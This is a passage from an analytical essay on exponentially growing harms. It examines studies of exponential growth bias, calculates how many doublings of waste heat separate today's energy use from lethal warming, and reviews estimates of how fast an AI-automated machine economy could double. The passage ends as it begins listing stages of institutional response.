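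Studies disagree on whether logarithmic charts help with predictions. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, report that people who saw the death toll on a logarithmic scale understood the course of the pandemic less well and predicted it less accurately. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues attribute such conflicts to researchers confusing reading a chart with predicting from it. That can explain the poorer understanding, but less easily the poorer predictions, unless people were guessing too high. In a warning, guessing somewhat too high may be better than guessing too low. Even so, stating the doubling time in plain words seems safer for the general public, because there is no axis to misread.

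### Do better estimates change what people support?

The evidence that these interventions change support for distancing is weaker. In the American experiments, both the warning and the step-by-step estimates raised support. If they had no effect, differences that large would arise by chance about once in fifty tries for the warning and once in forty for the estimates. Jäckle and Ettensperger asked their students about four measures separately. Support for limits on personal contacts rose by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time remote schooling did not clearly change. Because one of four outcomes can easily look significant by chance, the usual correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The contact result had p-values of 0.037 and 0.013 in two different tests, so it misses the corrected threshold in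 both, though only narrowly in the second.

Banerjee and colleagues found that people with more bias reported slightly less hand-washing and mask-wearing and were more satisfied with their government's response. The link with behaviour was weak, and the researchers do not claim that the bias caused the behaviour.

The largest of these samples produced the least encouraging result. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* describes a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020, with quotas to match the population by age, gender, language and province. Participants saw a linear chart of the country's cases, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and support for confinement did not differ between the groups. Romano and colleagues, however, found that the scale affected policy preferences. One difference from the American experiments is that the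 Canadians only had to look at a chart, whereas the participants who estimated in steps had to work out the alarming number themselves. Working out the number may be what persuades people, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

Supporting a lockdown on a survey is also much easier than living under one. The American and German participants gave their opinions right after making their estimates, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted a week or affected anyone's behaviour. Although the scenarios cover short time spans, they involve about as much compounding as a rise from 1 percent of a lethal level to the whole of it. Fifteen days at three days per doubling is five doublings, and the Swiss epidemic goes through ten. But the experiments don't test whether people can stay attentive for years, as they would need to with a harm that doubles every year.

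All the corrections also depend on somebody knowing the doubling time. During the pandemic, health authorities published case counts every day, but a new kind of pollution might have no agreed measurements for a long time. A doubling time is also useful only while it stays the same. The curves in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* slow down as they rise, to imitate the real pandemic, and anyone who kept doubling at the early pace would overshoot them.

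A systematic review would help sort out these mixed results. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* describes a review that had found about a dozen suitable studies by February 2022 and was expected to be submitted in June 2023, but no finished version seems to have appeared. The plan already ruled out a combined statistical estimate because the studies' methods differed too much.

These researchers also didn't test anyone who had to reach a decision with other people. Each participant estimated alone, mostly without a calculator, whereas a health ministry employs people who can work out a doubling time in seconds. An institution may have less trouble calculating the answer than getting those with authority to believe it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* argues for better charts because politicians can't be relied on to follow scientific advice that contradicts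 their gut feeling.

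## How many doublings separate a noticeable harm from a lethal one?

Detection at 1 percent of the lethal level has so far been only a convenient assumption. Waste heat is a good test of it because the physics is simple and the main quantities are well known. On the simplest estimate, a lethal amount is about ten doublings above today's. How many of those doublings would serve as warning depends on what people take as the sign of danger.

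### How the Earth sheds heat

The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt, or TW, is a trillion watts). Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent of it, and the planet absorbs the other 121,500 TW or so. It loses about the same amount by radiating infrared into space. Humanity uses about 18 TW, nearly all of which turns into heat.

The hotter a surface is, the more it radiates, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. (The Earth's average surface temperature of 15°C is 288 K.) If machines release extra heat, the surface warms until it radiates that much more. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance, per square metre, as

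absorbed sunlight + waste heat = g × σ × θ⁴.

Here θ is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and g is a number below 1 that allows for greenhouse gases, which send part of the radiation back down. Dividing the balance with waste heat by the balance without it removes g and σ:

new temperature / old temperature = (1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4).

A small percentage increase in heat raises the temperature by a quarter of that percentage. Today's 18 TW of waste heat adds 0.015 percent to the heat from absorbed sunlight, which warms the surface by about 0.01°C. Greenhouse gases matter far more at present. Balbi and Lingam put the heating from human greenhouse emissions at 2.7 watts per square metre and the heating from waste heat at 0.04.

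### Why sunlight adds less heat than fuel

Coal, uranium and the hydrogen in seawater hold energy that would stay there if nobody burned, split or fused them, so all the heat they release is new. Sunlight arrives anyway, and most of it would have warmed the ground if a solar panel weren't there. The panel's electricity also ends up as heat, but the panel adds new heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

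In the ideal case, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient solar panel replaces a surface that reflects 30 percent of sunlight. Balbi and Lingam show that each unit of energy the panel collects adds 0.3 units of heat to the planet, compared with a full unit from fuel. An economy that ran on such panels could use 3.3 times as much energy for the same warming, which allows 1.7 more doublings of energy use.

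They treat this as a lower bound on the heat, since real panels waste most of the light. A black panel that converts a fifth of the light absorbs five units of energy for each unit of electricity, and 1.5 of those are new heat if the ground used to reflect 30 percent. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat releases three units per unit of electricity. So for the same electricity, solar panels on bright desert sand may add as much as half the heat of fission, though they add none over ground as dark as the panel.

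Solar power collected on Earth can also cause only limited warming. If black panels covered the whole planet, they would absorb the 30 percent of sunlight that it now reflects, and the formula gives a warming of about 27°C. That would be deadly, but it would not boil the oceans. Sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down has no such limit, and it adds heat because it would otherwise have missed the Earth.

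### Three estimates of when the oceans would boil

Most published calculations use boiling oceans as the limit. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) starts from today's temperature of 288 K. To reach 373 K, the boiling point of water, the planet would have to radiate 2.81 times as much as it does now, or about 341,700 TW. Subtracting the sunlight leaves about 220,000 TW of waste heat, which is about 12,200 times today's energy use, or 13.6 doublings.

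Nachtrieb and Smith get a coefficient k of about 10 for the same event, which they call the "Kelvin Limit". Dividing by ln 2 gives 14.4 doublings, which would take 67 years at 15 percent growth a year. They use the same radiation law but start from a different temperature, the one at which a planet without greenhouse gases would radiate the sunlight it absorbs. This works out at about 255 K, or −18°C, and putting it into their formula reproduces their coefficient. From there, radiation has to rise 4.6-fold to reach the boiling point, which takes about 438,000 TW of waste heat. That is twice Naudé's figure, so it adds one doubling, but their slightly higher estimate of present energy use, about 20 TW, reduces the count by a sixth of a doubling.

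Greenhouse gases already keep the surface at 288 K, so Naudé's starting point is better. Using it would only shorten Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years to 62.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy instead calculates Earth's temperature without the greenhouse effect and then adds a fixed 33°C to account for it. His formula implies about 264,000 TW.

| Estimate | Greenhouse effect | Waste heat needed to boil the oceans | Energy use today | Doublings |
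|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudé | Scales with the radiation | 220,000 TW | 18 TW | 13.6 |
| Murphy | Adds a fixed 33°C | 264,000 TW | 18 TW | 13.8 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Left out | 438,000 TW | 20 TW | 14.4 |

The three agree to within one doubling, although the largest amount of heat is twice the smallest. Murphy finds that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century, the oceans would boil in just over 400 years. His point is that projecting past growth far into the future is absurd, and he expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades.

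Naudé also applies his figure to an economy that grows 35 percent a year because of superintelligent AI, and gets about 26 years. He multiplies 35 percent by 0.9 to get the growth rate of energy use, but mistakenly writes the result as 35 percent instead of 31.5 percent and divides by the wrong number. With 31.5 percent, the answer is 30 years, a figure that also appears elsewhere in his paper.

The 0.9 is a bigger problem than the slip. Naudé calls it a correlation, but a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how fast one grows relative to the other. Murphy puts long-run growth at roughly 3 percent a year for the world economy and roughly 2 percent for energy use, so energy use has grown about two thirds as fast. Nobody knows whether that ratio would hold in a much faster-growing economy, but if it did, Naudé's 30 years would become 40.

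Naudé also doesn't think that more efficient computers would change much, because erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. But Zhu and Zhu (2026), in their preprint *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, say that today's best logic operations typically release 100,000 times that minimum. Closing the whole gap would allow almost 17 doublings of computing without any extra energy, though they doubt that useful computers can get close to the limit. Physical industry has much less room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and he expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy.

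### Ten degrees of warming

People would die long before the oceans boiled, as Naudé also points out. Sweat cannot cool the body once the wet-bulb temperature (the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) reaches 35°C, and about six hours in those conditions is fatal. The table uses his radiation formula to calculate the waste heat that would cause several levels of warming. Balbi and Lingam take most of these levels from earlier research on habitability.

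| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of global biodiversity | 10,400 TW | 9.2 |
| 10°C | Heat stress across many species | 17,800 TW | 9.9 |
| 12°C | Large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals | 21,500 TW | 10.2 |
| 42°C | The planet begins to lose its water | 87,900 TW | 12.3 |
| 85°C | Oceans boil | 220,000 TW | 13.6 |

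10°C is a reasonable stand-in for the lethal level. Some people might survive it near the poles, and a fast collapse of farming might kill most people sooner. The exact choice matters little, because only one doubling separates 6°C from 12°C.

One percent of 17,800 TW is 178 TW, about ten times what humanity uses now, and it would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C. The global average temperature can change by that much from one year to the next. Even a thermometer network that could detect the trend would not reveal the cause. The added heat would be 0.35 watts per square metre, an eighth of the present heating from greenhouse gases, so most people would attribute the extra warming to carbon dioxide.

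(Murphy's paper makes waste heat look somewhat larger than this. He puts it at about a tenth of the planet's current energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it radiates. But he spreads the waste heat over the Earth's cross-section, while scientists state the imbalance per square metre of the whole surface, which is four times as large. Measured in the same way, the ratio is nearer one thirtieth.)

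A tenfold rise in energy use, on the other hand, would be impossible to miss, because somebody has to build the power plants and pay for the fuel. A government that treated energy use itself as the warning sign could start counting today, 9.9 doublings before the lethal level. If it waited for 0.1°C of warming, it would have 6.6 doublings left, and if it waited for a full degree, it would have 3.3. If energy use doubled every year, that would be about ten years, six and a half years, and three years and four months, respectively.

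The one-percent assumption is therefore too pessimistic if a government acts on the calculation, and probably too optimistic if it waits until waste heat has done damage. Waiting seems more likely, because few people would recognise growing energy use as a harm when it looks like prosperity.

### Feedbacks and the slow ocean

All these figures leave out the ways warming causes more warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Balbi and Lingam say their formula probably underestimates the warming for this reason. They checked it against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe in 2100, with waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36°C, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. This is a loose test because the formula is meant for the whole planet, and wind can carry heat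 out of a region.

If feedbacks doubled all warming, 0.1°C and 10°C would each take only about half as much waste heat. Both would come one doubling earlier, so they would still be 6.6 doublings apart. Feedbacks shorten the warning time only if they grow stronger as the planet gets hotter, because each unit of waste heat then causes more warming than it did earlier.

The ocean causes a different problem. The balance formula gives the temperature at which the planet finally settles, and the sea takes a long time to warm up. Zhu and Zhu use a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree. If waste heat doubled every year, all the heat released by the time it reached 17,800 TW would add up to about 8.1 × 10²³ joules. That is enough to warm the planet by 1.7°C, even if none of it escaped into space. Thermometers would thus show less than two degrees at a moment when the machines were already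 producing enough heat for ten. (The capacity comes from slow warming over decades. Fast warming would have less time to spread into deep water, so the surface would probably heat up more than this.)

The delay postpones both detection and deaths, so its effect depends on how society can respond. On the same assumptions, waste heat would have reached about 1,000 TW by the time thermometers showed 0.1°C of warming. A society that could shut machines down quickly would still have about 6.6 doublings before the temperature had risen by ten degrees. If it could only stop energy use from growing, it would have to do so within about four doublings, because a steady 17,800 TW would eventually cause ten degrees of warming.

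### Harms that outlast their cause

Machines stop producing waste heat when they shut down, and the planet then slowly radiates the excess away, but carbon dioxide and many industrial poisons remain. Zhu and Zhu point out that the greenhouse gases already in the air would keep heating the planet long after emissions ended.

Freezing emissions may not be enough to prevent lethal harm. Suppose a pollutant that nothing removes has been doubling every year and has reached half its lethal level. Emissions are then adding 35 percent of the lethal level per year. If governments let emissions keep growing, the pollutant becomes lethal in one year. If they freeze emissions at the current rate, it becomes lethal in 1.4 years, about five months later. Only ending the emissions keeps the pollutant below the lethal level, and even then it stays at half that level until somebody finds a way to clean it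 up.

Late symptoms make matters worse. Murphy recalls that *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on computer models of population, industry and pollution, stressed how such delays lead to overshoot. In those models, the damage from pollution could appear decades after its cause, when industry had already grown far past what the planet could sustain. In a faster-growing economy, a much shorter delay would have the same effect. If a pollutant doubles every year and takes three years to make people ill, it goes through three of the 6.6 doublings, an eightfold increase, before anyone has a reason to look for it.

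### The claim of a limit within 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu's main result is that the planet will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They multiply the warming left before 1.5°C, about 0.3°C, by the heat capacity to get a remaining budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is now gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so the budget lasts 6.5 years.

This calculation is a rough forecast of when greenhouse warming will pass 1.5°C, and it has almost nothing to do with waste heat or AI. In the preprint, Zhu and Zhu describe the yearly gain as waste heat that the planet has failed to emit, but they acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause. Humans use about 5.7 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, less than 3 percent of the gain. Zhu and Zhu also state that the calculation leaves out AI.

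They then suggest that uncontrolled growth of AI could use up the budget in four to five years, but don't calculate how. To use it up with waste heat, AI would need to release an average of roughly 200 to 430 TW over that period, or 11 to 24 times humanity's current energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2024 at 1.5 percent.

A threshold of 1.5°C is also the wrong one for a claim about survival. Zhu and Zhu say that passing it would cause an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem. Warming of that size raises the risk of abrupt and lasting changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, but it is not a known point of collapse, and it is far below the 6 to 12°C in the research that Balbi and Lingam draw on. The similarity between the 6.5 years and the 6.6 years of warning for a harm that doubles annually is a coincidence. Zhu and Zhu assume that the planet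 gains the same amount of heat every year, so nothing in their calculation doubles.

### Poisons and self-replicating machines

Waste heat warms the planet roughly in proportion to its amount, so it has a small effect even at 1 percent of the lethal level, whereas a poison with a threshold dose may have no effect at that level. If the body can clear a poison without damage up to a quarter of the lethal dose, doctors who wait for patients will see nothing until two doublings before the lethal dose, though children and sick people might react one or two doublings earlier. A laboratory that can measure a millionth of the lethal dose could detect the poison about twenty doublings ahead, but only if somebody thinks to test for it and already knows that it is dangerous.

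A harm that grows faster can also be easier to notice. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, studied hypothetical microscopic robots that turn living matter into copies of themselves. Building a kilogram of such robots would release around 100 megajoules of heat. A population that copies itself in half the time gives off that heat twice as fast, so an observer can detect it when it is half as large.

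In one of Freitas's cases, the robots multiply on the seabed and each takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. He calculates that instruments could detect that the robots were warming the water once there were about 20,000 tonnes of them worldwide, when they had used less than a billionth of the carbon in the sea. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, far more than the 6.6 in the standard example, but at 1,000 seconds each they take just over eight hours. Faster copying would leave less time after detection. Robots that copied themselves ten times as fast would be detectable at a tenth of the mass, which adds 3.3 doublings, but all 33 would take only 55 minutes.

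The robots' heat would eventually slow them down, because too much of it would destroy the living matter they feed on. Freitas finds that if the Earth's average temperature is not to exceed 27°C, robots that live on land and can double every 100 seconds reach this limit when they amount to only 0.001 percent of all living matter. About 17 doublings remain at that point, which would take 28 minutes at full speed. But after each doubling, twice as many robots must share the same heat allowance, so the next doubling takes about twice as long, and all 17 take about seven months. If the robots are to add no more than about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to what climate monitoring would detect immediately, they need about 20 months.

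His robots are speculative, and he assumes that authorities are watching for them. Unexplained heat is useful evidence of them because they are hidden and nobody wants them there. A machine economy's heat would come from factories and data centres with known owners and paying customers, so a government would learn little from satellite heat measurements that it could not already learn from electricity bills.

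## How fast could a machine economy double?

At today's growth rates, the ten doublings between current energy use and a lethal amount of waste heat would take centuries. A world economy that grows by 1.8 to 2 percent a year doubles every 35 to 39 years. Some parts of the economy grow faster. Data centres use about 15 percent more electricity every year, so their use doubles in just under five years. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) notes that the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years.

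Binder blames this slow growth on a shortage of workers, which robots would end. Extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, and its owner could then buy another. Physical production would compound, and its doubling time would depend on how long the machines took to build a second set.

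### From purchase records to a growth rate

Binder calculates that time from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government's latest detailed tables cover 402 industries and are for 2017. Binder explains the calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The third part is the LessWrong post that puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year. The calculation has four steps.

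1. The tables show what each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.
2. Companion tables show what equipment and buildings each industry needs and how quickly they wear out.
3. Robots and computers replace the workers. Every job needs time in a data centre, physical jobs also need a robot body, and the economy has to produce both.
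4. Whatever remains after replacing materials and worn-out equipment goes into new capacity. A method of the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

A made-up economy with a single product shows how the last step works. It makes 100 units a year and uses up 50 of them as materials. It also has 60 units of equipment, of which 10 wear out every year. If people consume 40 of the remaining 50 units, the last 10 only replace worn-out equipment and the economy never grows. If people consume nothing, 40 units a year are left to expand the stock of equipment after replacements. The growth rate is then 40/60, or 0.67 per year, and the economy doubles in about twelve and a half months.

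To grow as fast as possible, an economy with hundreds of products must also make them in the right proportions. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output today but would be about 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from about 5 percent to about 20 percent.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the row above.

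| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Factories and equipment take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. He summarises the result as a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years once construction delays are included.

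The essay also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, apparently by doubling the ten-month figure that leaves out delays and more expensive mining. The last row includes both, along with a standard economic model of saving, and gives 2.2 years for round-the-clock shifts.

Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth, since solar panels and nuclear plants require more capital. Binder estimates that the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. But the solar calculation assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply.

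These estimates are based on real purchases, and calculations for 18 wealthy countries gave similar results. But Leontief was forecasting five years ahead for an economy much like the one in his tables, whereas Binder is describing one in which machinery has 16 times its present share. The series is a set of blog posts, and Binder wrote the appendices with heavy help from AI and calls them less polished than the main text.

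### The first doublings are slower

Today's economy can't switch to the fastest-growing mix immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition industry by industry while keeping consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. With today's operating hours, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, 1.9 more to double again and 1.5 more to double a third time.

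Round-the-clock shifts would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back to about four. The model also assumes that a planner directs all investment towards growth, and without one, early growth would probably be slower.

This pattern could mislead a government that monitors energy use for signs of danger. A doubling in 4.3 years means growth of about 17 percent a year, hardly faster than data centres are growing today. Even an observer with no exponential growth bias might expect the second doubling to take another 4.3 years, but it would take less than half that.

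### Could doubling times keep shrinking?

Binder's one-year estimate assumes that factories keep using 2017 methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he looks for faster ones. Machines don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could also use equipment that is cheaper and wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again once robots make labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton.

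These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is most confident about removing the offices and least sure about how far equipment can be simplified or workers can replace machinery. His comparison with older methods covers only 97 industries.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In the series' simplest model, an economy that would double about every four months without delays takes more than seven months to double if all new equipment needs half a year to enter service. Better machines can't shorten the doubling time much further unless construction speeds up too.

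In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect much larger gains, though they call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They imagine three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they suggest might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. In the second, robots build more robots, and in the third, machines work at microscopic scale.

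For the robot stage, the note makes two rough estimates of how quickly robots could multiply with current physical technology and abundant AI, and both give a doubling time on the order of a year. The thought experiment behind them assumes robots build their factories from scratch without human help. In reality, people would help and owners would convert existing factories, so the first doublings might be faster. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years.

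The appendix nevertheless ends with an estimate of "a few years" instead of one. Ten doublings take a decade at one year each, but three decades at three years each. The similarity to Binder's result is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because he cites the note and thanks Davidson for comments on his work.

Davidson and Hadshar then ask how experience would speed up the growth. They argue that if robots and similar machines become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about 3 times before costs halve. For computer hardware it takes 1 to 2.5 doublings, and for energy 2 to 10. They conclude that the number of robots would double 1 to 5 times before the growth rate doubled.

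Suppose a machine economy takes a year to double for the first time. At a constant growth rate, ten doublings would take ten years. If the growth rate itself doubles after every five doublings, they take seven and a half years. If it doubles after every three, they take about five years and four months, and if it doubles after each one, they take about two years.

This pattern cannot last. If the growth rate kept doubling after every three doublings, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. Davidson's earlier report on explosive growth, for the foundation Open Philanthropy, lists the prediction of infinite output in finite time as a standard objection to such models. Some limit must stop the acceleration, but output could become large enough to do serious damage before then.

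Binder's table gives a reason to doubt that acceleration would be this strong. Making labour free shortens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.1 years, because most of the capital is in factories, machines and power plants. Cheaper robots alone would therefore speed up growth only slightly. To double the growth rate, almost everything else the machine economy builds would have to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of equipment could be the bottleneck.

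One estimate of how far the process might go starts from the number of robots that sunlight could power. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would run about 100 trillion humanoid robots at the efficiency of a human body, a billion times as many as anyone has built. Generating that much power from fuel would warm the planet by about 6°C. Applying the experience curves to this billionfold increase gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on median ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure is absurd, and the other two come from the same method, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

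Living things are another comparison. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar take this as proof that fairly complex replicators can be that fast, but concede that flies may also be too weak and simple. Slower-breeding animals such as rats are closer to what an economy would need, which is one reason to speak of doubling in days or weeks. The comparison shows that fast replication is physically possible, but flies don't have to smelt metal or lay power lines, so it doesn't show that an industrial economy could replicate as quickly.

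The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes more of an engineering approach, starting from energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day pays back its energy in ten days, so an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow at a continuous rate above one tenth per day. With current technology, the payback time for solar power is about a year and a half.

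Binder designs a solar panel that has to last only one year, a thin plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground. The whole system, including power lines and the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. It needs solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder also cautions that robots and computer chips, with their much longer supply chains, might limit the economy's growth more than energy does.

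### If some work still needs people

All these estimates assume that machines can do every task that production requires. Growth economists have a standard argument that even a small exception would matter. If more of one task can't easily make up for less of another, as extra engines can't make up for missing brakes in a car, the task that is hardest to improve limits the whole economy, however productive everything else becomes.

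*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys several models in which bottlenecks limit growth. In a 2017 study by Aghion and colleagues, AI that generates ideas could in principle make growth run away, but sectors that are hard to improve keep it bounded. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion in 2026, even though AI in their model can automate the production of both goods and ideas. The survey also describes another 2026 model in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Economists therefore disagree more about how quickly machines will remove bottlenecks than about whether bottlenecks matter.

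*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues for physical bottlenecks. Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. The paper defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it. If computing power is finite, people can keep such a job because automating it is too expensive. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if no amount of computing can automate the task. These conclusions follow from the paper's assumptions, but one of those assumptions, that essential physical bottlenecks exist, is a question for robotics.

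Binder replies that workers replaced by machines could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then machines could probably do the last tasks too.

A 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings, however. In terms of waste heat, it would bring energy use to about 360 TW and warm the planet by about 0.2°C. For labour not to interrupt the ten doublings to a lethal level, people would have to be necessary for no more than about one task in a thousand. The reply is therefore good enough for an enormous industrial boom but not for lethal waste heat, unless machines do take over the remaining tasks along the way. (A harm with a lower lethal level might need fewer doublings.)

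### Expensive haircuts and unwanted cars

Machines also make human services relatively more expensive. A hairdresser's wages have to keep up with those in more productive industries, even though a haircut takes as long as ever. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever still needs human time, and that part of the economy grows slowly.

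*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine counterarguments to the idea that AI could speed up growth roughly tenfold, to about 30 percent a year, which would double the economy every 2.6 years. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that such growth could ever last, and cost disease is one of the main arguments in its response, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023).

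Binder accepts that cost disease is real, but he measures output in physical goods rather than dollars. This is the right measure for a physical harm. If people spent most of their money on nurses and concerts, GDP could grow modestly while the heat produced by factories doubled every year.

The Foundation's argument about diminishing returns also applies to factories. Binder's method assumes that twice as many machines produce twice as much. In growth models, an economy can compound forever only if output rises in exact proportion to capital. If output instead rises with capital to the power of 0.9, growth eventually fades, but slowly. After ten doublings of capital, output per machine would have halved, so with the same share of output reinvested, the stock of machines would be growing about half as fast as at the start. The argument therefore doesn't rule out ten doublings.

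Demand is a harder problem. The Foundation warns that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty housing developments. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that states could put the output into an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder adds that if two equal countries have the machines and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years.

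Rivalry is a plausible but unproven motive for such growth. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a forum remarked that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, without addressing whether governments would let them.

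### Ore, oil and chips

Mining is only about 1 percent of American output, so it can become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder finds that if every kind of mining needed five times as much capital, the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts would rise from about 11 to 17 months. Most of the increase would come from oil and gas. Building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil, so the switch to other energy sources would have to come within two doublings.

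Copper is the most worrying of the metals he considers in detail. Miners dug ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about half a percent. In an economy ten times as large, they would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it may rise a hundredfold or more. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the equipment has to be somewhat larger.

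This analysis stops at ten times the present economy, which is only 3.3 doublings. Beyond that point, Binder's optimism rests mostly on general reasons, such as substitution and better technology. It may be justified, since Davidson and Hadshar correctly note that past predictions of growth running out of some essential resource have often failed. But input-output tables from 2017 provide little evidence about an economy a thousand times as large. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes too far in the other direction. It claims that energy constraints already rule out explosive growth but doesn't calculate when they would take effect.

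Computer chips might be an earlier obstacle. One reader argued that cutting-edge chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it could hold back the whole economy, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not in the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but admitted he had not investigated this in detail.

Binder's test with more expensive machine labour partly supports him. If a robot body cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in about two years with today's operating hours. But the estimate he uses for the human brain's computing power plausibly ranges over four orders of magnitude, so the real requirement could be well over ten times his central figure. Binder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he doesn't expect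 that to last.

### The premise about AI

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth expect far less than any of this. In a widely cited analysis, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI stays at its 2023 level. The two forecasts barely conflict, since Acemoglu estimates what limited AI adds to an economy of human workers, while Binder calculates what happens when the workers are machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly describes slow-growth forecasts as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and allows that they may be right.

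Slow adoption could postpone a machine economy even if the technology worked. Binder considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. If firms hesitate for ten years and then build at full speed, governments have ten more years to prepare, but any growing harm still doubles just as fast once it starts. Hesitation lengthens the doubling time only if it continues while the machines multiply, for example through slow approval of each new factory.

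It is still unproven that AI will be able to do all the necessary human work, including physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because the hardware is already good enough and machines under human remote control have long done skilled work. That is a reasonable argument about what such an AI could do, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one. Binder writes that current systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. The robots he cites can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, while the machine economy in his calculation has to build steel mills, power plants and chip factories and keep them running without people.

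## How long do institutions take to act on a growing threat?

A machine economy might double every year or two. Governments often need longer than that to write a rule, although in an emergency they have closed a country within days. A response to a threat has six stages, and any of them can take up most of the time.

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
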